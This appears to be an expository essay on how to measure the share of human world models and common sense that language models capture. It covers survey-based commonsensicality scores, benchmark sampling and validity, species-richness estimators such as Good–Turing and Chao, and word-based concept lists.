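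Similarity carries over more easily, since we can compare two incomplete pictures with each other. But Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, point out that merely similar things are always similar in some respect, and which respect can matter. A landscape with a hungry tiger may be very like the same landscape without one. A model could match a person's picture of the grass perfectly and miss the tiger. We could use human interests to decide which respects count, which is less of a problem here than it was for Treanor, because the aim is to match how people see things. Psychologists can also measure which things people treat as alike. Still, different people, such as a zookeeper and a botanist, may care about different parts of the landscape.

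Habgood-Coote's measure covers only knowledge, so it needs a new rule to account for false beliefs. We could take the answers that a person has ruled out, rightly or wrongly, and measure what share of them the model has ruled out too. Suppose Rosa and Tom both came to the party. The model knows this, but Ani is sure that only Rosa came. Ani has ruled out three answers: neither, only Tom, and both. The model has ruled out the first two, so it scores two thirds, even though it and Ani disagree about who was there. With ten possible guests, two people could each be certain who came and disagree about every guest, yet they would share 1,022 of the 1,023 answers each has ruled out, a match of 99.9%. Comparing them guest by guest would give a sensible score, but only because someone has supplied a list of possible guests.

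### Who sets the question?

Habgood-Coote finds the bare claim that Dorcas knows more than Xenia fishy, and thinks most people would ask "about what?" Habgood-Coote holds that the context of the conversation normally determines which question the comparison concerns, and that the comparison may be indeterminate when it doesn't. If you want to train for a marathon and a friend says to ask Lizzie because she knows more than Rich, the friend means more about training for marathons. On this view, the claim that "the model has 60% of a human world model" is incomplete until someone specifies what the 60% is a percentage of.

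He considers two alternatives. One is to use the person's own questions, those they are looking into or can ask. That would suit the aim of matching a human, but a nurse and a fisherman would then set different tests. The other is to measure everyone against a single enormous question, such as "how are things?" A general coverage score needs this second option.

"Everything" probably doesn't pick out one question. Habgood-Coote points out that even "the 1990s" can be divided more or less finely. A complete account of the decade might include only the major events, or also what the British prime minister John Major had for breakfast on 4 February 1991. The word "everything" doesn't settle the level of detail, and each level gives a different set of complete answers. People with different concepts also divide things differently, so there may be no single set of answers on which to compare them.

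Suppose that knowing everything meant knowing the answers to a vast number of independent yes-or-no questions. Answering any one of them would rule out half of the possible complete sets of answers, and answering ten would rule out 99.9%. If we scored people by the share they could rule out, a child and a professor would both score almost 100%. We could avoid this by counting the questions each of them can answer, but someone would first have to list the questions.

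The idea of total knowledge also faces a serious logical objection. Patrick Grim argued that there is no set of all truths, because any set has more subsets than members and each subset gives rise to at least one separate truth. The objection matters less for coverage, which depends only on what people believe.

Habgood-Coote thinks we can do without an overall comparison, since it is easy to see why you might care who knows more about plumbing but hard to see why you would care who knows more all things considered. He seems to dismiss the overall comparison too quickly, because people who ask how much of our understanding a machine has acquired do care about it. But his view can explain why we are so confident that an adult knows more than a child. The adult does better on almost any question we would think to ask, so it makes little difference which question we choose.

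A language model and a person each know things the other doesn't, so which of them knows more depends on the questions they are asked. The model can give the boiling points of a few thousand solvents, for example, while Cynthia knows what is in her fridge.

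## Whose world model? How far people agree on common sense

A language model that doesn't know what is in Cynthia's fridge has missed part of Cynthia's world model, but perhaps no part of a human world model in general. "A human world model" can mean one person's, what everyone shares, what most people hold, or everything that anyone holds. Suppose Cynthia, her neighbours Omar and Lucia, and a language model have these beliefs:

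| Belief | Cynthia | Omar | Lucia | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass breaks when dropped | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Milk left on a hot stove boils over | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Guests should take their shoes off at the door | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tomatoes belong in the fridge | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bread goes stale faster in the fridge | no | no | yes | yes |
| The bins go out on Thursday | no | yes | no | no |
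| There are four beers in Cynthia's fridge | yes | no | no | no |

The model's coverage, with equal weights, then depends on whose beliefs make up the total:

| Whose world model | Items in total | Items the model has | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia's | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Omar's | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Lucia's | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| What everyone shares | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| What most people hold | 4 | 3 | 75% |
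| Everything anyone holds | 7 | 4 | 57% |

The list of beliefs that everyone shares can only shrink as more people are added, and including a toddler who knows nothing about glass or stoves would empty it. A list of every belief that anyone holds soon contains contradictions as it grows. If Lucia believes tomatoes should be kept out of the fridge, her belief goes on the list beside Omar's belief that they should be kept in it, and no consistent model can score 100%.

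Majority views can contradict each other too, even if each person's views are consistent. Suppose Cynthia thinks the soup needs salt and pepper, Omar thinks it needs only salt, and Lucia thinks it needs only pepper. Most think it needs salt, most think it needs pepper, and most think it doesn't need both. Choosing a single person avoids this problem, but then the score applies only to that person's world model.

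If people agreed about nearly everything except private matters, such as their own fridges and bins, we could leave those matters out, and the choice of whose world model to use would hardly affect the score. Researchers can measure how far people agree.

### What 2,046 people agreed on

Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, tried to measure how far people agree on common sense, using 4,407 statements from seven sources. Someone had treated each statement as obvious, or at least as plausible enough to persuade other people. The examples here come from Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), who used the same statements to test large language models in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*.

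| Source | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People asked for a statement about a given topic | 832 | 5 is a lot bigger than 1 |
| Aphorisms from books | 709 | A doctor and a farmer know more than a doctor alone |
| ATOMIC, a collection made for AI research | 697 | If Max attracts Sam's attention then Sam feels curious about Max |
| Political campaign emails | 668 | Partisan politics and the Democrats have held up real change |
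| People asked to complete a sentence | 630 | If Alex sees a bat he will poke the bat |
| ConceptNet, another collection used in AI research | 581 | A ball is round |
| News articles | 290 | A low covid positivity rate should allow for restrictions to be loosened |

The raters were 2,046 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person rated 50 randomly chosen statements, so each statement got about 23 ratings. For each statement, they said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

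The prediction about other people matters because a belief can be widespread without anyone relying on others to hold it. The philosophy paper *Publicity and Common Commitment to Believe* sets a stricter standard, under which something is public to a group only if all members believe it, all are committed to believing that all believe it, and so on. Whiting and Watts stopped after one step, people's predictions about what others believe, which is about as far as a survey can reasonably go.

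They combined the answers into a score they called commonsensicality. If p is the share of raters who agree with a statement, then

consensus = 2 × |p − 0.5|

awareness = the share of raters who correctly predict the majority's view

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness).

Of the 22 people who rated the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed with it and 21 expected most people to agree. This gives the statement a consensus of 73%, an awareness of 95% and a score of 83%. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 of 21 raters agreed, so consensus is only 14%. When opinion splits evenly, consensus is zero and so is the score, however well people predict each other's opinions. A statement that everyone rejects can score 100%, because the score measures how much people agree with each other about the statement.

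The median statement scored 70%. A statement would get that score if 77% of raters agreed with it and 91% expected most people to agree. In that case, nearly a quarter of raters would disagree with the statement.

Whiting and Watts found that plainly worded, fact-like statements about everyday physical reality scored highest. In Nguyen and colleagues' analysis of the same ratings, facts such as "The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church" scored 9.4 points higher on average than opinions such as "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love." Liu's slide summary of the original study, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, lists technology, natural science and geography among the high-scoring topics, and philosophy, social science and religion among the low-scoring ones. People also misjudged each other most in some of the contested areas. *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a project page from the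 researchers' laboratory, CSSLab, reports that people systematically overestimated how many others shared religious beliefs, but were almost perfectly accurate on average about technical topics.

### How much a group shares

High scores for single statements don't show that the same people agree on many statements at once. People could split three to one on every statement without any two of them agreeing on all the statements. Whiting and Watts therefore looked for groups whose members all gave the same answers to the same set of statements. They called the result pq common sense, where p is the share of all people who belong to the group and q is the share of all statements on which its members agree.

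This required every person's answer to every statement, about nine million answers in all, but the survey had collected only about 1% of them. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the rest from information about the raters and the statements. They then searched for matching groups on 50 statements chosen to range from widely shared to contested.

Liu reports that about 8% of people shared a quarter of the 50 statements, and that almost nobody shared half. The researchers thought these figures were probably too high, partly because their statistical model tended to predict more agreement than there was. But some features of the method would make agreement look rarer than it is. CSSLab explains that the model predicted a person's own view together with their guess about everyone else's. Two people who both thought a ball was round but guessed differently about other people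 would apparently not have counted as matching. The researchers also deliberately included contested statements, so the 8% is not an estimate of how much everyday understanding people share.

A reader commenting on the blog post *Regarding the use of common sense when evaluating research claims* (2024) complained more broadly that the researchers had picked statements that were easy to collect, often with confusing wording. That is a fair description of some of them, such as "We should sign up for the mailing list," which comes from the campaign emails. Aphorisms make up 16% of the collection, and two people who disagree about the sentence on the doctor and the farmer may only have read it differently. Nguyen and colleagues say the collection probably doesn't represent all of human common sense.

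The choice of statements explains only part of the disagreement, though. Raters classed 2,805 of the statements as opinions and 1,602 as facts. The facts scored 9.4 points higher on average, so removing every opinion would raise the overall average by only about six points. People would still disagree about many statements that seem plainly factual, although careless answers and badly worded statements must account for some of that.

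We therefore can't use the collection to measure how large the shared part of human world models is, but it gives us a reason not to assume that one person's common sense represents everybody's.

### Who was asked

Nearly all the raters lived in the United States. About 62% had at least a four-year college degree, half were Democrats, and 26% were Republicans. The same blog commenter objected that the sample leaned towards women and educated people. The objection about education is reasonable, but only 51% of the raters were women.

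Magubane (2024) quotes Whiting as saying that age, education and political leaning did not significantly influence a person's level of common sense. This level is how often a person matches the majority and correctly predicts it. Equal levels don't show that two groups have the same beliefs, because Democrats and Republicans could match the majority equally often but depart from it on different statements.

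Differences between cultures are likely to be larger than those among American online workers. *Common sense* (2013), a review for researchers who study traditional knowledge of nature and medicine, gives examples. Trobriand Islanders considered it common sense that diseases arrive with gusts of wind from the east. Some of the Ao-Naga of north-east India told one of the reviewers that insects can see at night because they cannot close their eyes. In China, women traditionally do not wash their hair for a month after giving birth. These anecdotes, collected over many years, show how a list of beliefs that looked obvious in one place could omit what seems obvious in another, but they don't show how many people in each place held the belief or still do.

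A list of what most people in the world believe would leave out nearly all the beliefs distinctive to the Trobriand Islanders, because few people hold them. Giving each culture its own list would keep those beliefs, but someone would have to decide where one culture ends and another begins. Magubane reports that Whiting and Watts saw a cross-cultural study as a logical next step.

### Answer keys that people dispute

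Most tests of common sense for AI give each question one official answer, without addressing whose common sense that answer represents. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a high score then shows only that a model resembles the test's designer. They cite audits discussed in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* by Ying and colleagues (2025). In these audits, new annotators often disagreed with each other, and relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers.

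Suppose a test has 100 questions and most people reject the official answer to 25 of them. Someone who always gave the majority's answer would score 75%. A model that scored 95% would have missed only five questions, so despite its higher score it would disagree with most people on at least 20 of the 25, perhaps because it picked up accidental cues in the wording. A quarter is the highest share found in the audits, so the effect would be smaller on a test with fewer such questions.

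Annotators make mistakes and some questions make no sense, so not every disputed answer reflects a real difference in belief. But Nguyen told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2024) that what passing such tests implies about a model "depends on who you're asking."

### Language models as survey respondents

Nguyen and colleagues scored language models against human ratings instead of an answer key. They asked 35 models the same two questions as the people about all 4,407 statements, in separate conversations. A model's consensus was the share of statements on which it agreed with the human majority. Its awareness was the share on which it correctly predicted the majority's view, and its commonsensicality was again the square root of their product. They scored people the same way and compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated.

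Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the human median of 79.4%. The best, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and ranked above 64.5% of the people. Tossing a coin for every answer would score about 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, the newest model, was released in August 2025 and scored 75.7%. All the others were released between 2022 and mid-2024, so the ranking doesn't show how the models of late 2026 compare with people.

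The people had a slight advantage because their own votes helped decide the majority. When the researchers added each model's vote, GPT-5's score rose to 77.0% and the ranking of the models barely changed.

The score seems to measure something quite different from general ability. Google's Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller model from 2022, scored 80.4%, higher than GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OLMo-7B, a small open model, had similar scores of 75.4% and 72.7%. But on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test based on simple science facts, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.6% and OLMo-7B scored 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

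One reason is that the score rewards agreeing with the majority even when the majority is wrong, so a model that rejects a popular error scores lower. This is a serious defect if the goal is to measure whether a model is right about the world. It is less serious if the goal is to measure how much of a human world model it has, because people's mistakes are part of their world models.

But GPT-5's two results show a problem with measuring coverage, too. It agreed with the majority on 71.9% of statements and correctly predicted the majority on 79.6%, so it sometimes knew what people thought and disagreed with them. GPT-5 lacked the items it disagreed with if having an item means believing it, but it had some of them if having an item means knowing that people believe it. A person's world model includes rough versions of other people's, so it contains both kinds of knowledge, as separate items.

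A perfect score would also be an odd target. A respondent who scored 100% would agree with the majority about every aphorism, campaign slogan and household fact in the collection. That would be very unlike an ordinary person, since the median score was 79%.

### Language models as whole populations

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used each model to simulate a population. If a model answered "yes" to a statement with 90% probability, they treated this as a population in which 90% of people agreed. They then scored each statement's commonsensicality in the simulated population and compared it with the score among real people. This comparison tests whether the model reflects how divided people are, so it doesn't require choosing between one person's view and the majority's.

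The researchers measured the match with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no such relationship. The best models reached 0.43. When the researchers repeatedly split the human raters into random halves, the halves correlated at 0.60 on average.

That 0.60 understates how consistent people are. Each half had only about 12 ratings per statement, so chance affected the scores considerably. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which corrects for this, two full groups of raters would correlate at roughly 0.75. The models' scores were compared with the full group, so they fell further short of people than the published comparison suggests. But different models captured different parts of the human pattern. A formula that combined all 35 models accounted for 36% of the variation in the human scores, equivalent to a correlation of 0.60,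 compared with 17% for the best single model.

Newer models weren't always better at this. GPT-3.5 reached 0.33, but the later GPT-4o reached only 0.13. Many models answered "yes" or "no" with near certainty even when people were divided. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this comes from the later stages of training, which reward a model for settling on a single preferred answer. A model trained this way may give the majority's view about tomatoes in the fridge without indicating that anyone disagrees.

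## Sampling from a domain that nobody has listed

Suppose we want to measure what most adults in one country expect to happen in a kitchen. Nobody has a list of these expectations from which to choose questions. If we take questions from wherever they are easy to find, as Whiting and Watts did, the score applies only to that collection.

A sample from a sampling frame, such as the librarian's catalogue, can support a claim about the whole even if the chances of selection are unequal, as long as we know them. Suppose the library keeps 900,000 of its million books in a main hall and 100,000 in a foreign-language room. The librarian draws 250 books at random from each and finds 10 French books in the hall's sample and 210 in the room's. French books make up 44% of the combined sample. But 4% of the hall is 36,000 books and 84% of the room is 84,000, so the library has about 120,000 French books,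 or 12%. The librarian couldn't make this correction without knowing how many books the hall and the room each hold.

Someone who writes 250 questions about falling objects and 250 about promises can't tell whether that equal split is representative, because nobody knows how much of a human world model each topic takes up.

### Rules in place of a list

Educational testers can estimate how much of a domain someone knows without a list of everything in it. In the 1960s the educational researcher Wells Hively and his colleagues proposed defining what a test covers by a rule for writing its questions. For example, there are 90 two-digit numbers, so the rule "add two two-digit numbers" defines 90 × 90 = 8,100 questions. Testers call such a set a universe of content. If a pupil correctly answers 80 of 100 questions drawn at random from this set, we can estimate that they would get about 80% of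 the 8,100 right, give or take eight percentage points.

We could do the same for part of a kitchen. A rule might generate questions of the form "If this object falls from this height onto this surface, will it break?" With 20 objects, five heights and ten surfaces, it defines 1,000 questions. The rule also settles what counts as a separate question, since two questions differ whenever they name a different object, height or surface.

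But this rule leaves out milk boiling over. A second rule could add that, and would produce 50 questions or 5,000 depending on how many pans and burner settings its author listed. A model that was good at breakage and bad at boiling would score well or badly depending on that number, as happened when we split the kitchen items into variants. In arithmetic, the curriculum limits the author's choice because the school has decided that pupils should learn to add two-digit numbers, but nobody has written a curriculum for a human world model.

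Some rules generate infinitely many questions. For example, "Are there fewer than n beers in Cynthia's fridge?" is a different question for every whole number n. We can't give all of these an equal chance of being drawn, because the chances must add up to 1, and infinitely many equal chances add up to either zero or infinity. Unequal chances would work, but the score would depend on them, as it did on the weights for Cynthia's beliefs. We can therefore get both a total and a sample from a rule, as long as we accept its author's decision about what belongs in the total.

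### How benchmark designers choose questions

In AI research, a benchmark is a set of test questions with a scoring method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. It describes the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and records how the designers drew that sample.

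Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. The most common approach, which 55.2% used at least in part, was to define a range of tasks and deliberately choose from it. Designers wrote at least some questions by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks and reused data from older benchmarks for 42.6%.

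Reused questions were written for another purpose, which can limit what they measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show how a model would do with awkward ones. Even a random sample supports claims only about its source, such as a database of academic papers from which a designer draws passages.

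The reviewers also looked for evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Just over half of the benchmarks, 53.4%, came with any, even counting those whose designers merely argued that their questions reflected what users want. Only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that few designers draw questions in a way that supports a claim about a larger domain.

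### Checking tests against each other

Without a list, researchers can still check whether related tests agree. If two benchmarks both measure everyday knowledge, they should rank models in roughly the same order, and those rankings should be more similar to each other than to the ranking from a test of something else.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or whose results depended on how the models formatted their answers. Among the rest, model rankings on knowledge benchmarks matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks about as well as they matched rankings on other knowledge benchmarks. The scores therefore gave no sign that the two kinds of benchmark measure different abilities.

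For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, Desai and colleagues estimated that a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. They also examined BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks.

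A general ability that raises scores on everything would also make unrelated tests agree, and Desai and colleagues didn't remove its influence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) addresses a version of this problem. Larger language models do better on most benchmarks, so when researchers apply statistical methods designed for human test-takers, the main "ability" they find is often little more than the language model's size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, and which allows for measurement error. It predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than an existing method that doesn't allow for measurement error.

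These comparisons can identify a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, but not knowledge that every benchmark leaves out. For example, two kitchen tests that cover only breakage could rank all models in the same order, and a model could pass both without having learned that burnt toast smells.

### Why rare items tell us about missing ones

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much a sample has missed. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, trace the idea to the Second World War, when Alan Turing and I. J. Good were breaking German ciphers. Turing and Good needed to estimate how often rare code elements occurred, including ones they hadn't yet seen. Ecologists later used the same mathematics to estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of them.

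Suppose 25 people each list eight properties of a fridge, which makes 200 mentions. After we merge different wordings of the same property, there are 60 distinct properties:

| How often a property came up | Properties | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 20 | 20 |
| Twice | 10 | 20 |
| Three times or more | 30 | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 200 |

Common properties such as "keeps food cold" give almost no evidence about what is missing, because they would have come up in nearly any sample. The 20 properties that came up once are more informative. The sample could easily have missed any of them, so it probably missed others like them.

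To make this exact, imagine shuffling the 200 mentions and looking at the last one. Its property is new, compared with the 199 before it, only if that property came up once in total. That is true of 20 mentions out of 200, so the chance is 10%. The next person to speak should therefore have about a 10% chance of mentioning something new. This is the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next mention is new ≈ f₁ ÷ n

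where f₁ is the number of properties that came up once and n is the number of mentions. The list already holds about 90% of what people would mention next. Ecologists call this figure the sample's coverage, as in *On species richness and rarefaction*, but it is a share of mentions, whereas coverage of a world model is a share of items.

The statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate the smallest number of missing items. The shuffled mentions help here too. The last mention belongs to a property that had come up exactly once before only if it came up twice in total, which is true of 20 mentions. So there is about a 10% chance that the next mention will be one of the 20 properties that have come up once, or 0.5% for each of them. Properties that nobody has mentioned are presumably no likelier to come up, on average, than these. Together the unmentioned properties have a 10% chance, and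 if they average at most 0.5% each, there must be at least 20 of them. With f₂ for the number of properties that came up twice, the formula is

missing properties ≥ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) = 20² ÷ (2 × 10) = 20.

The fridge therefore has at least 80 properties that people might mention. The list of 60 includes at most 75% of them, but about 90% of the properties people mention next would already be on it, because the missing ones rarely come up.

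According to Chao and Colwell, the estimate is close to the true number when all the rare items have about the same chance of turning up, however much the common ones vary. Otherwise it can be much too low. *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model* reports a simulation with 1,000 kinds of item. After 1,000 draws, the sample contained about 389 of them on average, and Chao's formula gave an average total of 786. After 8,000 draws, it gave 994.

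### Shakespeare's unused words

In 1976 the statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used this kind of reasoning to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew. His surviving works contain 884,647 words, 31,534 of them distinct. He used 14,376 of these distinct words only once and 4,343 only twice. These counts treat "girl" and "girls" as two words, and anyone designing a vocabulary test also has to decide whether to count this way.

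They first estimated how many new words would appear in a newly discovered body of his work of the same length. The formula f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ and so on, where f₃ is the number of words he used three times, gave about 11,430. They then estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words he never used, for a vocabulary of at least 66,500. Chao's later formula gives a lower minimum of about 23,800 unused words.

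The first estimate is more reliable than the second because it only doubles the amount of text. To predict what t times as much new text would contain, the formula multiplies f₁ by t, f₂ by t², f₃ by t³ and so on. With t = 100, one extra word in f₃ changes the prediction by a million. Statisticians therefore shrink the later terms when predicting for much larger amounts of text. This makes the predictions more stable, but they then depend on how the terms are shrunk.

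### Lists of properties that people give for concepts

Psychologists who study concepts often ask people to list properties, as in the fridge example. *Property Norms*, from the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) in Cambridge, contains lists for 638 concepts, each from 30 people. Researchers use the number of properties listed for a concept to measure how much people associate with it.

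Canessa, Chaigneau and colleagues (2021), in *How to carry out conceptual properties norming studies as parameter estimation studies*, pointed out that these numbers are only estimates of unknown totals. Asking the same number of people about each concept doesn't make the totals comparable, because thirty people might list nearly all the properties of a spoon but only a small share of those of a car. In *CPNCoverageAnalysis*, Canessa and colleagues (2023) recommend that researchers instead keep asking people until the lists cover a similar estimated share of each concept's properties, and they provide software for working out how many people that takes.

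Lagos, Chaigneau and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Just Count*, applied one of Chao's estimators to property lists. In simulations based on data from three languages, it was more accurate than counting the listed properties. Their version treats each person as one draw, because the eight properties that someone lists are not eight independent draws. For the fridge, this multiplies the estimated number of missing properties by 24/25, which lowers the minimum estimate from 20 to 19.

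The simulations show that the method can recover a total from a partial sample. But a simulation has to have a total built into it, so these results don't show that *fridge* has a definite number of properties.

Some topics seem to have a more definite size than others. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) analysed 28 sets of lists on topics such as fruits, holidays and the characteristics of a good team leader, and estimated the size of each topic in two ways. The first method measured how quickly new answers became rarer as more people were asked, and extended the trend. The second used overlaps between people's lists. Suppose one person names 15 illnesses and another names 31, including five of the first person's. The second person has named a third of the first list. If 31 is also about a third of all the illnesses people might name, there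 are about 93.

For fruits, the two methods estimated totals of 53 and 73. The lower estimate must be too low, since the 33 people had already named 62 fruits, but the two are similar. For the characteristics of a good leader, one method gave 261 and the other 1,165. Part of that gap may come from the statistical models that Weller and colleagues fitted. But the domains also differ, because people learn fruits as a set of named kinds, while they can describe a good leader in almost any words they like. Much of a human world model seems closer to the leadership example.

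### How many theorems does a model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the same mathematics to language models with a method they call KnowSum. To estimate how many mathematical theorems a model knew, they:

1. asked it 30,000 times for 20 theorems
2. discarded any answer that they couldn't find in Wikipedia or two mathematical databases
3. merged answers that led to the same page, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras"
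4. counted how many theorems came up once, twice and so on
5. used a version of the Good–Turing method to estimate how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers.

They did this for nine models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. At first they accepted only names that contained the word "theorem". They then repeated the count with a broader definition that also allowed eleven other words, such as "lemma", "law" and "conjecture". These are the results for six of the models:

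| Model | Listed, "theorem" only | Estimated total | Listed, broader definition | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,266 | 1,703 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 974 | 2,410 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,289 | 2,645 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 147 | 293 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 162 | 203 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 122 | 478 |

GPT-3.5 listed more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total because more of its theorems were rare. Similarly, Gemini listed 298 diseases, with an estimated total of 306, while DeepSeek listed 193, with an estimated total of 752. The researchers checked the listed diseases against a medical database that contains 11,872 diseases.

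The broader definition doubled GPT-4o's estimated total but lowered DeepSeek's and Gemini's. A model can't know fewer items under the broader definition, because it includes everything the narrow one does, so some of the estimates are unreliable. Li and colleagues tested their method by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part would contain. The predictions were good, but they extrapolated to at most three times as many answers, while the published totals extrapolate to 100 times as many.

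A larger problem is that the method counts what a model would eventually say in reply to one request. Clearer instructions raised the totals, and so did settings that make answers more random. The estimate was 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It's more likely that Claude kept repeating the same theorems than that the small model knew six times as many.

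For diseases there is a simpler method, because we can sample from the database. We could draw 500 entries at random and ask the model about each one. This would estimate what share of the listed diseases the model knows about, including those it rarely mentions unprompted. We could also ask about symptoms and causes, whereas KnowSum gives credit for naming a disease. Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the name of a theorem is not the same as understanding it.

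To calculate a coverage score, we also need to know how many items people and the model share. Chao and Colwell describe an extension of Chao's formula that estimates the minimum number of species shared by two places, and *Saved in translation?* applies it to medieval literature in French and Dutch. We could use it to compare people's lists with a model's. But dividing one minimum by another doesn't give a minimum share. If people have at least 80 properties and share at least 40 of them with the model, dividing the minimums gives 50%, but the true share could be 38% (45 out of 120) or 75% (75 out of 100).

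### Where a world model breaks the assumptions

All these estimates require a fixed rule for when two mentions count as the same item. CSLB's researchers treated "tastes good", "is delicious" and "is yummy" as ways of saying that an apple is tasty, which seems reasonable, but many cases are less clear. Suppose a second researcher goes through the fridge list and merges ten of the properties that came up once into five, because pairs such as "hums" and "makes a low noise" seem to mean the same thing. There are now 55 properties, of which 10 came up once and 15 came up twice. The minimum total falls from 80 to 58, and the chance that the next mention is new falls from 10% to 5%, although the answers haven't changed. The estimates depend on the rarest answers, whose wording is often the hardest to match.

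Counting concepts poses the same difficulty. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. They grouped people who answered alike, treated each group as having its own version of the concept, and used one of Chao's formulas to estimate how many versions they had missed. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions. They expect that more questions would reveal more versions, so the estimate depends partly on how many questions they asked.

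If we fix the items in advance, as with the rule about objects, heights and surfaces, we already know how many there can be. *Estimating the Richness of a Population* discusses this problem in archaeology, where researchers sometimes define classes of stone tool by combining features before they look at any tools. The definitions set a maximum number of classes, and Chao's formula doesn't account for that maximum.

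The population being sampled must also stay the same. A forest doesn't usually gain species while an ecologist counts them, but a question can cause Cynthia to form a new belief, as Dennett's listeners may have done about zebras and overcoats. Changing the group of people can matter even more. Weller and colleagues had lists from two groups, of 24 and 23 people, all given the same instruction to write down every holiday they could think of. The method based on overlaps estimated 100 holidays for one group and 200 for the other.

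Finally, every item must have a real chance of coming up. Someone describing a fridge might mention that it hums, but will hardly ever mention that it is heavier than a grape. A property that nobody would mention is never among those that come up once or twice, so it doesn't affect either estimate. Chao's minimum of 80 properties is still correct even if a fridge has infinitely many, but we can't use it to work out how many there are.

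The Good–Turing estimate holds up better because it doesn't need a total. Turing's problem involved an almost endless supply of rare code elements. Even if nobody could complete an inventory, we could say that a list contains about 90% of what similar people would mention next if asked the same question. We could also ask a model about each property on the list. If it accepted all the properties that came up at least twice and none of the others, it would agree with 180 of the 200 mentions (90%) and 40 of the 60 properties (67%). Both figures would measure how well the model matches what people say about fridges, so a model could score 100% on both without knowing that a fridge is heavier than a grape.

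## Concept lists: counting words in place of concepts

A researcher who asks people for the properties of a fridge has already decided that *fridge* is a concept. Covering the rest of what people understand would require a list of concepts to ask about. Psychologists and linguists have made several such lists, mostly from words, because words are easy to collect and dictionaries already separate them. Nobody has managed to separate beliefs in the same way.

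### How a word gets onto a list

WordNet, a database of English that Princeton researchers began in the 1980s, sorts words into groups of synonyms called synsets, each of which stands for one meaning. "Sofa" and "couch" belong to the same synset, while "bat" belongs to one for the animal and another for the club used in sports. There are about 117,000 synsets, but many don't reflect what ordinary people think about. In *THINGS*, Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) point out that WordNet includes concepts that only experts could identify, such as "tobacco hornworm", and classifies hydrants as "discharge pipes".

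Hebart and colleagues wanted a list of everyday objects, with photographs of each, for research on vision and the brain. They started with about 40,000 English words and two-word phrases that other people had already rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Keep nouns with a concreteness rating of at least 4 | 8,671 |
| Remove unsuitable nouns by hand | 3,397 |
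| Use WordNet to merge synonyms and separate different meanings | 3,228 |
| Keep objects that people name as expected from a photograph | 1,854 |

The second stage removed "moon", "father", "doctor", "garden", "dinosaur", "night" and "music". It also removed "newspaper", because a viewer might identify a newspaper by reading it. In the last stage, at least ten people typed a name for the main object in each photograph. This eliminated 1,374 concepts, 706 of them because people used a more general name. For example, they typed "bird" for a blue jay, though they may still have known what a blue jay is.

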